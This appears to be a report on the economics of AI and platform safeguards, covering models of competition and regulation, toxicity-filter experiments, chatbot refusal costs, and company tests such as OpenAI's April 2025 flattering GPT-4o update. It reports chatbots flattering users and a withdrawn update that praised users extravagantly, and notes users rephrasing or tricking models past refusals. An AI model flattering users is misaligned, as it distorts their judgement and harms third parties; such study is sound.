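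But Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. If a newcomer is about to launch the safer chatbot, the established company will lose the $50 million anyway. If launching first keeps the newcomer out, the company is left with $110 million instead of $50 million, so the $30 million becomes worth spending. Competition discouraged the safeguard in the two-firm game, but it encourages this one because the customers who switch are moving to the safer product.

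Economists dispute how far Arrow's result extends. Joseph Schumpeter had argued in 1942 that large firms with market power do much of the innovating. Shapiro thinks the two views are compatible. In his account, a firm innovates when doing so can win or protect profitable sales and the firm can keep enough of the gain, and rapid imitation by rivals weakens the incentive. A company that spends years learning how to make a chatbot less flattering without making it unpleasant may gain little if others can copy the result in weeks.

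Arrow's example was also an invention that cuts costs. *Product Innovation Incentives* examines a new product sold alongside the old one and finds that the ranking can reverse. In its model, a monopolist selling both products has a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer competing against the old product's seller if, and only if, the new product is of higher quality. An established firm may therefore have more reason than a newcomer to launch a safer version if buyers consider it better, but the replacement effect still holds if they think it lacks something.

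### Restraint that heads off a law

In the two-firm game, the legislators dropped their law once both firms had adopted the safeguard. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers a possible explanation. Getting a law passed takes the public time and money, so firms can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves just enough that it isn't worth the effort.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4, leaving a net gain of 6. If the firms voluntarily provide safety worth 6, the law would add only another 4, which is no more than the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign. The public still gains 6, and the firms avoid the stricter part of the law. The firms would need to offer only 1 if campaigning cost 9, and nothing if no campaign were possible.

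The theory therefore predicts more restraint where the public can organise more easily. Maxwell and his co-authors tested this with data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more where membership had grown. Growing membership may also reflect other pressures on firms, such as more demanding neighbours or employees. A chemical plant rarely loses customers by polluting less, so these cuts are closer to ordinary safety spending than to a safeguard that reduces demand.

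In this simple version, the public can't lose from pre-emption, because it could still have campaigned if the firms had offered too little. It can lose if the campaigners are only some of the people the law would protect. Suppose the law would also be worth 15 to children and teachers who take no part in the campaign. The firms' offer gives everyone 60% of the law's benefits, which is enough to satisfy the campaigners. The offer's total benefit is then 15, compared with 21 from the law after campaign costs. The public can also lose if firms drop the safeguard after the campaigners disband, or if a small voluntary step persuades legislators to abandon a law they would have passed without a campaign.

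*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models a common type of voluntary agreement, in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to firms that meet environmental goals. It finds that these agreements may be weak tools that governments fall back on when political opposition has made a tax impossible, whereas earlier work had treated them as a low-cost way to pre-empt inefficient regulation. Firms that join a voluntary agreement may therefore be trying to avoid a law, or they may have already defeated one.

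Pre-emption also invites free riding, because when legislators drop a law, every firm escapes it, including those that showed no restraint. Even if one firm's restraint were enough to stop the law in the two-firm game, that firm would earn 78 and its rival 133, and neither would volunteer. Pre-emption is easier for a dominant firm, or for an industry that can bind its members.

Some firms restrain themselves because they want a law. Innes and Sam (2008) list prompting tighter standards that raise rivals' costs as one motive for voluntary pollution cuts. In the game, a firm that adopts the safeguard alone earns 70, but it would earn 95 if a law then forced its rival to adopt it too. Innes and Sam also mention avoiding liability, deterring boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. Outsiders who see only that a firm adopted a safeguard will find it hard to tell which of these motives it had.

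### Advertising and subscriptions

A firm's source of revenue also affects how strict a safeguard it prefers. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model a social media platform that decides how much offensive content to remove. Users range from 0 to 1 in how extreme their posts are. More extreme users enjoy posting more, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. Removing the most extreme posts drives away the people who write them but attracts milder users.

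A platform funded by advertising earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. A subscription platform also cares how much each user will pay. Liu and his co-authors' model has one number for the pleasure of reading and another for the pleasure of posting. In one illustration, they set these to 0.25 and 0.2. An advertising platform that removed nothing would then attract only the most extreme 47% of potential users. If it removed everything above 0.71 on the scale of extremeness, it would lose the most extreme 29%, but the other 71% would all join.

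At that limit, the mildest users find the platform only just worth using for free. To charge them, a subscription platform has to be more pleasant, so it sets the limit at 0.41. A planner maximising users' welfare would choose about 0.61, between the two platforms' limits. More generally, advertising platforms moderate under a wider range of conditions than subscription platforms, but less strictly when they do.

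The business model also affects whether a platform wants accurate moderation tools. A subscription platform always gains from better accuracy, because it can charge for the improvement. An advertising platform may prefer a less accurate tool even when a better one is free, because its errors let some extreme users stay and see advertisements. This happens when users don't mind much if the platform removes their posts. If they mind a lot, both kinds of platform want the better tool.

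Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with the written policies of 103 social media platforms. Only two did not moderate content, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive policies. This fits the model, but a written policy may differ from what moderators do, and the researchers regard the comparison as preliminary.

The model is harder to apply to chatbots. It assumes a single platform, so departing users don't strengthen a rival. Moderation is also profitable in the model only because one user's posts spoil the site for others. Chatbot users don't normally see each other's conversations, so refusing one person's request doesn't make the product more pleasant for anyone else. The developer loses that user without attracting milder ones, unless it can win customers by advertising its restraint.

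### Safety investment in an AI supply chain

Competition has a more favourable effect in Tsoy's model of a provider that supplies a language model to competing firms such as travel agencies. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the language model, then bargains with each agency separately over an access fee. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and then the agencies choose how much to sell. Everyone anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last one.

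The agencies pay for accidents, for instance when a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider has no liability and loses no reputation, so it benefits from safety only through higher fees. (Tsoy finds similar results when the provider is liable.)

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking business from other agencies. It counts all of these sales as a gain, although some are only a transfer from its rivals. It therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. From Tsoy's formulas, the agency's own gain from a small cut in its costs exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

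(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is 2.33. If β, the rate at which extra data reduces accidents, is 1, each agency aims for about 53% more effective safety data than the industry's combined profit would justify.

Adding more competitors doesn't necessarily make the chatbots safer. Each agency in a crowded market sells less, so it saves less by preventing accidents. With the same parameter values, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety data each agency aims for by about 17%, though that amount is still above the level that is best for the industry.

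The provider's safety training helps every agency, so it becomes more valuable as their number grows. With enough agencies, the provider may do so much training that they add none of their own. But the provider keeps only part of the value it creates, because each agency bargains for a share. Suppose the fee is a flat subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and the provider's data transfers to the agencies' work at a rate of ρ = 0.5, where 1 would be perfect transfer. As long as the agencies still add some training, the provider collects only a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. It collects even less under per-token fees, which discourage the agencies from selling.

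The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider for more safety, but they negotiate one at a time, so this payment doesn't happen. This is another collective action problem, here among customers. The provider doesn't always underinvest, since intense competition can make the agencies value safety more than the industry as a whole does. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum standard would raise safety investment, but that a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or make agencies give up the technology.

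All of this depends on the assumption that more safety investment never makes the model less useful, so it doesn't apply to safeguards such as the homework watermark. Tsoy defends the assumption by arguing that firms already aim for the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and that more training data only helps them reach it more exactly. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and treats the competing firms as alike.

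Tsoy doesn't work through the case without this assumption, but the same equations cover it. In this kind of market, a safeguard that lowers what buyers will pay by a dollar hurts a firm as much as a dollar of extra cost per unit. If one of five firms adopted an unpopular safeguard alone, it would therefore lose more than the industry as a whole, by the same factor of 2.33, because its rivals would pick up many of the lost sales. If the products were close substitutes, with γ at 0.9, the factor would be more than four.

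## Independent experiments on how much use a safeguard costs

In these models, the loss to a firm that adopts a safeguard alone depends on how many customers dislike the safeguard and how many of them can find a rival without it. Companies can measure this on their own users. Outside researchers can't change Facebook's feed or ChatGPT's answers, but some have changed what volunteers see in their browsers, and others have found cases where a chatbot's behaviour already varies by chance.

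### Hiding toxic posts

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in the summer of 2022, mostly through advertisements on Twitter (now X), and had them install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen participants, while the other 351 saw everything.

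The extension scored each text by the share of human raters likely to find it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. It hid everything that scored above 0.3, usually within half a second, and other posts moved up to fill the gap. Neither the advertisements nor the installation page mentioned toxicity. The extension hid about 7% of content and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

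| Daily use on a desktop computer | Change | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes | −9.2% |
| Time on YouTube | −0.6 minutes | −6.8% |
| Time on Twitter | −0.4 minutes | no clear change |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −2.3 | −27% |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −0.6 | −6% (weak evidence) |
| Time on 38 related sites without the filter | +1.8 minutes | +22% |

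The number of advertisements on Facebook fell more than the time people spent there, because advertisements appear between posts in the feed and people scrolled through about 25% fewer posts. The count includes the few advertisements that the extension hid, so the fall reflects how people chose to use Facebook.

These figures give a rough idea of M, the lost margin in the profit test. Facebook charged about $6.72 per thousand advertisement views in the United States in 2022, so 2.3 fewer views a day cost it about 1.5 cents per user per day, or between $5 and $6 a year. For 100 million similar users, the loss would be more than $500 million a year. But the participants were heavy desktop users, and the extension didn't work on phones, so the figure for a typical user could be quite different.

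The estimates are also less certain than the percentages suggest. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues combined nine measures of use into one index, which fell by 0.054 standard deviations. When they recalculated the margin of error with each person's days grouped together, the fall was significant only at the 10% level, though the fall on Facebook alone was still significant at the usual 5% level.

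Much of the lost use seems to have moved elsewhere. The three sites lost roughly 2.3 minutes a day in total, and related sites gained 1.8, mostly on other social media such as Reddit. These estimates imply that about four fifths of the lost time moved to related sites, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 3.4 minutes. The share that moved was far lower after Meta's outage in 2021. But the filter reduced use more among people who had been seeing a lot of toxic posts, and they could still find such posts on Reddit.

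Participants who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. The average toxicity of their own posts fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Other users benefit from this, but the platform can't charge them for it.

Use may still have fallen for a simpler reason. Platforms arrange their feeds to hold attention, so removing any 7% of the posts might make them duller. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that the mix of topics barely changed, which is evidence against one version of this explanation. A better check would hide the same number of posts at random from a third group. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, ran a second experiment that included such a group, but they did not study engagement. They had skipped the two-week baseline to keep the study short, and without it the sample was too small to detect changes in use.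 The 2025 result has therefore not been checked this way.

### Why people may use something more and like it less

A filter can reduce the time people spend on a site and still make them better off. Someone may dislike hostile posts but be unable to resist opening the comments to see the fight, so more hostile posts would raise that person's use and lower their welfare. A company could still argue that a drop in use shows the filter has made the site worse for people. Economists often reason this way, because people presumably prefer what they freely choose.

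In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a future task. People seemed to want more after a hateful post than after a similar neutral one, which suggests that the hateful post had bothered them, though the evidence was weak. Profanity alone made no difference to the amount they wanted, and people found a profane post more entertaining than a clean version.

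In a ProMarket article, one of the researchers suggests that regulators monitor which usage metrics platforms design their algorithms to increase, and check how well those metrics match users' long-term welfare.

The 2026 experiment followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, and those with the toxicity filter reported worse mental health. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with everyone else's, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect. The filtered group also felt lonelier, and the harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that hostile posts also tell people what their friends are arguing about, and that the filter cut them off from that information. They suggest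 that platforms label toxic posts instead of hiding them, or moderate friends more lightly than celebrities and institutions.

About half of the 1,394 people who enrolled dropped out of the analysis, though at similar rates in each group. If the result holds, a platform that filters toxic posts could lose advertising revenue and make some of its users feel worse, while still reducing the harm that hateful posts do to other people. An outsider could not tell from a rise or fall in use which of these effects was larger.

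### What a refusal costs a chatbot

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request withholds something the customer asked for, so any loss of use should be easier to see. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time (voters can also declare a tie). Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other chatbot gave an ordinary answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, so people seem to object to the chatbot's judgement as well as to the missing answer. Voters were more forgiving when the request was plainly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal.

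These votes probably exaggerate the commercial cost. On Chatbot Arena, the rival's answer is already on the screen, and preferring it takes one click. Someone using a single chatbot has to open another and ask again. A vote also doesn't show whether anyone stopped using the product.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to measuring use by checking whether people sent another message after a refusal. People who make risky requests often stop after one message whatever the chatbot replies, so a simple comparison of refusals and answers would mislead. For Koala-13B, an early open model, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar requests.

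The method relies on chatbots choosing their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo began with the same request for a story in which a Disney character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and wrote the story once. When the requests are identical, whether a person gets a refusal is close to random, much as in a randomised experiment.

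Kireyev collected conversations from two public research datasets and kept those whose first message had at least a slight risk score on OpenAI's moderation tool. Another model then classified whether each first reply was a refusal. Few requests have an exact match, so Kireyev also used a statistical model that adjusts for the wording and risk score of every request. It estimates how much a refusal changed the chance of another message among users who were refused. The data allowed a precise estimate in 13 cases, each covering one model and one set of conversations.

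| Model and conversations | Change in chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general sample | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, extra risky requests | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
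| GPT-4o mini, extra risky requests | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13B | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, general sample | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| LLaMA-13B without chat training | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven cases, a refusal clearly made people less likely to continue. The other six are unclear for different reasons. For GPT-4.1 mini, the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.7 points, so refusals discouraged almost no one from continuing. For GPT-4o mini on risky requests, the loss could be as large as 11.5 points, or there could be none.

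GPT-3.5 Turbo is the exception, because people may have written more after it refused, many of them to get round the refusal. Of their next messages, 41% were empty, which made the chatbot try again and often give the answer it had refused. People did the same to a lesser extent in the other cases. Across all 13 cases, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into answering. Another message is therefore a poor sign that a customer is satisfied, and the table probably understates how much refusals annoy people.

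The total loss of use also depends on how often a model refuses. In the general sample for GPT-4o, 540 of 14,848 conversations began with a risky request that the model refused. A drop of 7.6 percentage points in the share of those that continued comes to about 41 conversations, or 0.3% of the total.

The estimates could still be wrong if the adjustment misses some feature of a request that affects both whether the model refuses and whether the person continues. In six of the 13 cases, that feature would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to explain away the result. In the other seven, a smaller effect would be enough. The method also works badly for the strictest models. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few answered ones for a precise comparison.

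The models are old, with GPT-4.1 mini the newest, and the conversations end in July 2025. Both datasets come from free public sites that attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models, so Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products. Results for the same model also varied between users. A refusal by GPT-4o caused a drop of 7.6 points in the general sample and 2.9 points in the sample with extra risky requests.

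### How the wording changes the cost

A firm can refuse the same request in several ways, and some annoy people less than others. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people read prepared replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful, such as one for classic jokes. They told each person to imagine either a good motive, such as compiling a coffee-table book, or a bad one, such as finding jokes to offend people with. Some replies answered in full, and others refused flatly, explained the refusal or suggested a safer topic. A fifth kind, which the researchers call partial compliance, gave general information without the specific details and didn't mention refusing.

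People liked full answers best, whatever motive they were imagining. Partial compliance was next best, lowering ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. But the nine language models that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom replied this way, and the automated scoring models that developers use in training often ranked partial compliance last.

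Participants may have preferred partial compliance to refusal partly because they did not notice that the chatbot had held something back. They rated each reply immediately and had no real need for the information. Someone who did need it might discover later that the answer was useless, and think less of the chatbot than if it had refused.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot sometimes admitted that it couldn't answer. When these refusals were rare, adding an honest explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. People were still more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, which gives developers little incentive to make their chatbots admit ignorance. But refusals didn't lower people's satisfaction with the chatbot's other answers.

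Kireyev's data suggest that wording affects behaviour as well as ratings. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals cut the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. Pasch likewise found that voters punished detailed refusals less when those refusals engaged with the request. But neither study varied the wording at random, and a model may write longer refusals to requests that people care about more. Better wording could lower M for a modest writing and training cost, though people still wouldn't get the answer they wanted.

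### Do people return to a chatbot that flatters them?

Customers may not notice when a safeguard reduces flattery, unlike when it refuses a request. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then tested how this endorsement affected users in two experiments with 1,604 people.

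In one of two experiments, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot built on GPT-4o and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed half of the chatbots to treat the user's actions as justified and the other half to treat them as unjustified. People whose chatbot sided with them trusted it more, rated its answers 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The other experiment, in which 804 people read a made-up conflict and a single reply, gave the same two percentages.

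The flattering chatbot also left people 25% more convinced that they had been right in their own conflict, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Part of that harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who isn't the chatbot's customer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Science*, under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. Even one conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility.

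The 13% figure probably overstates how much use a firm would lose by reducing flattery. The alternative in the experiment was a chatbot instructed to find the user's behaviour unacceptable, which few companies would sell. A more realistic safeguard would make the chatbot agree when the user had a point and disagree when they didn't, which should put off fewer people. The figure is also based on what people said they would do when asked right after one conversation, and some of them may not have gone back to either chatbot.

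Participants called the chatbot objective or fair about equally often whether or not it flattered them. If people can't recognise flattery, they can't reward a company for removing it, and they will find the new version a little less pleasant. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might change their preferences if someone pointed out the flattery, as they would with an insincere friend, but the experiments did not test this.

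### Loyalty, advertisers and rivals

None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether they stayed loyal. The reduction in social media use held steady over the six weeks, so people showed no sign of getting used to the filter, but they also didn't know it was there. A platform that announced the same filter might lose people who objected to it in principle and gain the trust of others. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of the people who gave up for good did so after a single failure. That suggests one bad experience can matter, though some of those people may have been about to leave anyway. Companies can observe whether people return, as OpenAI could when it tested a more flattering GPT-4o on its users and Google could when it tested a text watermark on live users.

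The browser experiment also recruited only existing users. In Liu and colleagues' model, moderation attracts milder people, but they can't appear in a sample of heavy users, so the experiment measures the use lost to a filter and not any new customers the filter brings in. The experiment filtered a few hundred feeds and left everyone else's unchanged. If a platform filtered every feed, people would write fewer toxic posts, and use might fall further or recover as conversations became friendlier.

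Advertisers could make up for the lost views by paying higher prices to appear next to more pleasant posts. To offset a 27% fall in views, Facebook would need to charge about 37% more per view. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt that advertisers would respond so strongly. They point out that many advertisers complained about harmful content after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and that Twitter's average price per thousand views fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. They read this as a small response. A 61% fall doesn't look small, even if it lasted only a year, but so much else changed at Twitter in those years that the prices are weak evidence of how advertisers respond to harmful content.

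Rivals also didn't react during the experiments, because a browser extension on a few hundred computers is too small a change to provoke a response. Reddit had no filter, so people who missed the hostile posts could go there. If Reddit had filtered its posts too, Facebook use would probably have fallen less. Reddit might instead have noticed the new arrivals and relaxed its rules to attract more of them.

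Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated how rules on refusals affect competition between chatbots, using votes from the website Pasch studied, now called LMArena. Companies that keep their models private generally gave better answers but refused more often than models that anyone can download. The downloadable models could therefore compete for risky requests despite their lower quality. Requiring every model to follow the same refusal policy would remove this advantage and could concentrate the market among the companies with private models. This is a simulation based on votes, and it doesn't show what the companies would do. But it suggests that a developer with strict refusals and a better model would gain customers if a law imposed that developer's policy on everyone.

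## Tests companies ran on their own users, and what they decided

A company can measure how a safeguard affects use by running an A/B test on its own users, rather than relying on votes or a few hundred volunteers. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of these tests a day. Outsiders have seen very few that involve safeguards, but four cases show both how use changed and how managers responded.

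| Company and safeguard | Change in use | Decision | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, late 2017: fewer viral videos | About 5% less time, or 50 million hours a day | Adopted | Company announcement |
| Facebook, 2020: demoting posts that users called "bad for the world" | Fewer visits, size unknown | Adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits | Internal summary seen by reporters |
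| TikTok: 60-minute prompt for teenagers | 1.5 minutes less a day, from 108.5 | Adopted | State lawsuit |
| OpenAI, April 2025: holding back a more flattering model | Users returned more often to the flattering model, size unknown | Released the model, then withdrew it within days | Company statement and employees' accounts |

### Facebook's 50 million hours

Facebook (2018) announced with its results for the end of 2017 that it had cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told investors that this was about 5% of the total. It comes to about two minutes a day for each of the site's 1.4 billion daily users. Computerworld noted that the time had already fallen before Facebook announced its news feed overhaul in January 2018, although people often link the figure to that change. The overhaul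 favoured posts from friends and family, and Zuckerberg expected it to reduce the time further.

Revenue probably fell by less than 5%. In Fox Business' *Facebook Inc. (FB) Q4 2017 Earnings Conference Call Transcript*, David Wehner, the chief financial officer, said the changes mainly affected passive video watching, which earned Facebook less per hour than other uses. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, added that people who interact with friends and family view more posts, which leaves more room for advertisements. In the browser experiment that hid toxic posts, by contrast, the number of advertisements people saw on Facebook fell more than the time they spent there. The revenue a platform loses per hour can therefore vary widely, depending on how people would have used that time.

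Facebook's revenue for the quarter was 47% higher than a year before, with the average price of an advertisement up 43% and the number shown up 4%. The business was already growing fast, though, and might have grown faster without the changes. Wehner also told investors that changes to improve quality had contributed to a loss of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada, or about 0.4%. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reports that investors initially reacted badly to the results and the drop in time spent on Facebook.

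This is the clearest of the four cases of a company accepting a measured loss of use, but the sacrifice may have been small. Zuckerberg said the changes were good for users' well-being and argued that public videos and articles were crowding out the personal posts people valued most. If so, Facebook was accepting less use in the short term to keep its users. The company also chose to announce the loss, although Zuckerberg said it did not normally share figures on time spent. After a year of criticism over false news and foreign interference, the announcement helped Facebook show that it was taking its problems seriously.

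### A weaker filter for posts "bad for the world"

Facebook later asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world and moved those posts down the feed. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that people then saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. Facebook executives closely watch the number of these visits, which the company calls sessions.

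In an internal summary that the reporters read, the team wrote that the first results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a milder version, which demoted more posts but pushed each one down less. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the change.

Roose and colleagues give no size for that decrease, so Facebook may have turned down a safeguard that would have reduced visits by 0.1% or by 5%. A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over such decisions. Even if both statements are true, lost sessions could have been the main reason for the second attempt, and the summary mentions no other fault in the first version.

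If Facebook's teams generally had to eliminate any measured loss of use, their rule was stricter than the profit test, because they would have rejected even a safeguard whose other benefits outweighed that loss.

Facebook also held back safety tools for reasons other than a drop in use. Employees had developed a feature called "correct the record", which would have told users when they had interacted with false news. Policy executives vetoed it, according to two people familiar with the discussions, because they feared that most of the notices would go to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Another tool demoted "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract hateful comments, and Facebook limited it to groups for a similar reason. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, denied that politics or a drop in use had stopped either tool. He argued that the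 first had worked less well than hoped and that the second could punish publishers for their followers' comments.

After the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its internal quality scores for news publishers. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had never planned to make it permanent. A temporary safeguard is easier to approve because any drop in use lasts only a few weeks.

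### TikTok's one-hour prompt

TikTok introduced a tool that, by default, showed teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use in a day. According to a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, TikTok found in an experiment that the prompts reduced teenagers' average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107, or by 1.4%.

ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports from the lawsuit that TikTok had three measures of the tool's success. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was a reduction in screen time. The company allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if the tool reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%, about seven times the drop it measured. The executive Zhu Wenjia allegedly approved the tool on the condition that it had little effect on TikTok's "core metrics", according to Manila Bulletin's *TikTok was aware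 of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024), another copy of the same Associated Press story.

If the state is right, the tool easily passed the profit test. It barely reduced use of TikTok and could still earn favourable coverage, which helps with parents and perhaps with legislators. Parents could see the prompt, but only TikTok knew how little effect it had. A stricter limit would have reduced use more without necessarily earning more trust, since outsiders could not tell the difference. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that parents could also set their own limits, from 40 minutes to two hours a day.

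Kentucky's lawyers picked these documents to win a case, and some have innocent explanations. A company might review any feature that unexpectedly changed use by more than 10%, and TikTok might also have hoped the prompt would do more. Kentucky's evidence is stronger on what happened after the test, when the state alleges that TikTok knew how small the tool's effect was and did not try to make it more effective.

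### OpenAI's flattering update

The experiments on flattery in the previous section relied on people saying whether they would use a chatbot again, while OpenAI observed whether they did. In April 2025, it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and had narrowed many versions down to a handful. It ran A/B tests on a small number of users. They preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation.

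OpenAI also has staff talk to each new model at length before launch, a step it calls a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the newspaper that HH had felt off to them. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Managers released it anyway, and the rollout finished on 25 April.

Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user asked as a joke about opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began fully restoring the previous version the next day.

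OpenAI gave its own account a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. None of its tests before launch measured flattery, although its rival Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI wrote that it had launched the model because the users who tried it liked it, and that this was "the wrong call". It promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.

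The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged flattery, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss flattery. If the employees are right, managers overruled a specific objection rather than a vague unease.

Returning to the old version removed only part of the flattery. That version dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. When a company removes a safeguard in the same update that brings improvements customers want, restoring the safeguard can mean losing those improvements.

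OpenAI also took months to introduce a reminder to take breaks. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may have used it more. OpenAI's safety researchers proposed reminding users to take a break during very long sessions. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an extract from the same investigation, the safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. OpenAI added the reminder only after reports of severe harm to some users.

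### What OpenAI's managers asked for next

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. It validated users less and challenged delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of the 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment.

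Some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, sent employees an urgent message he called a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to it told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

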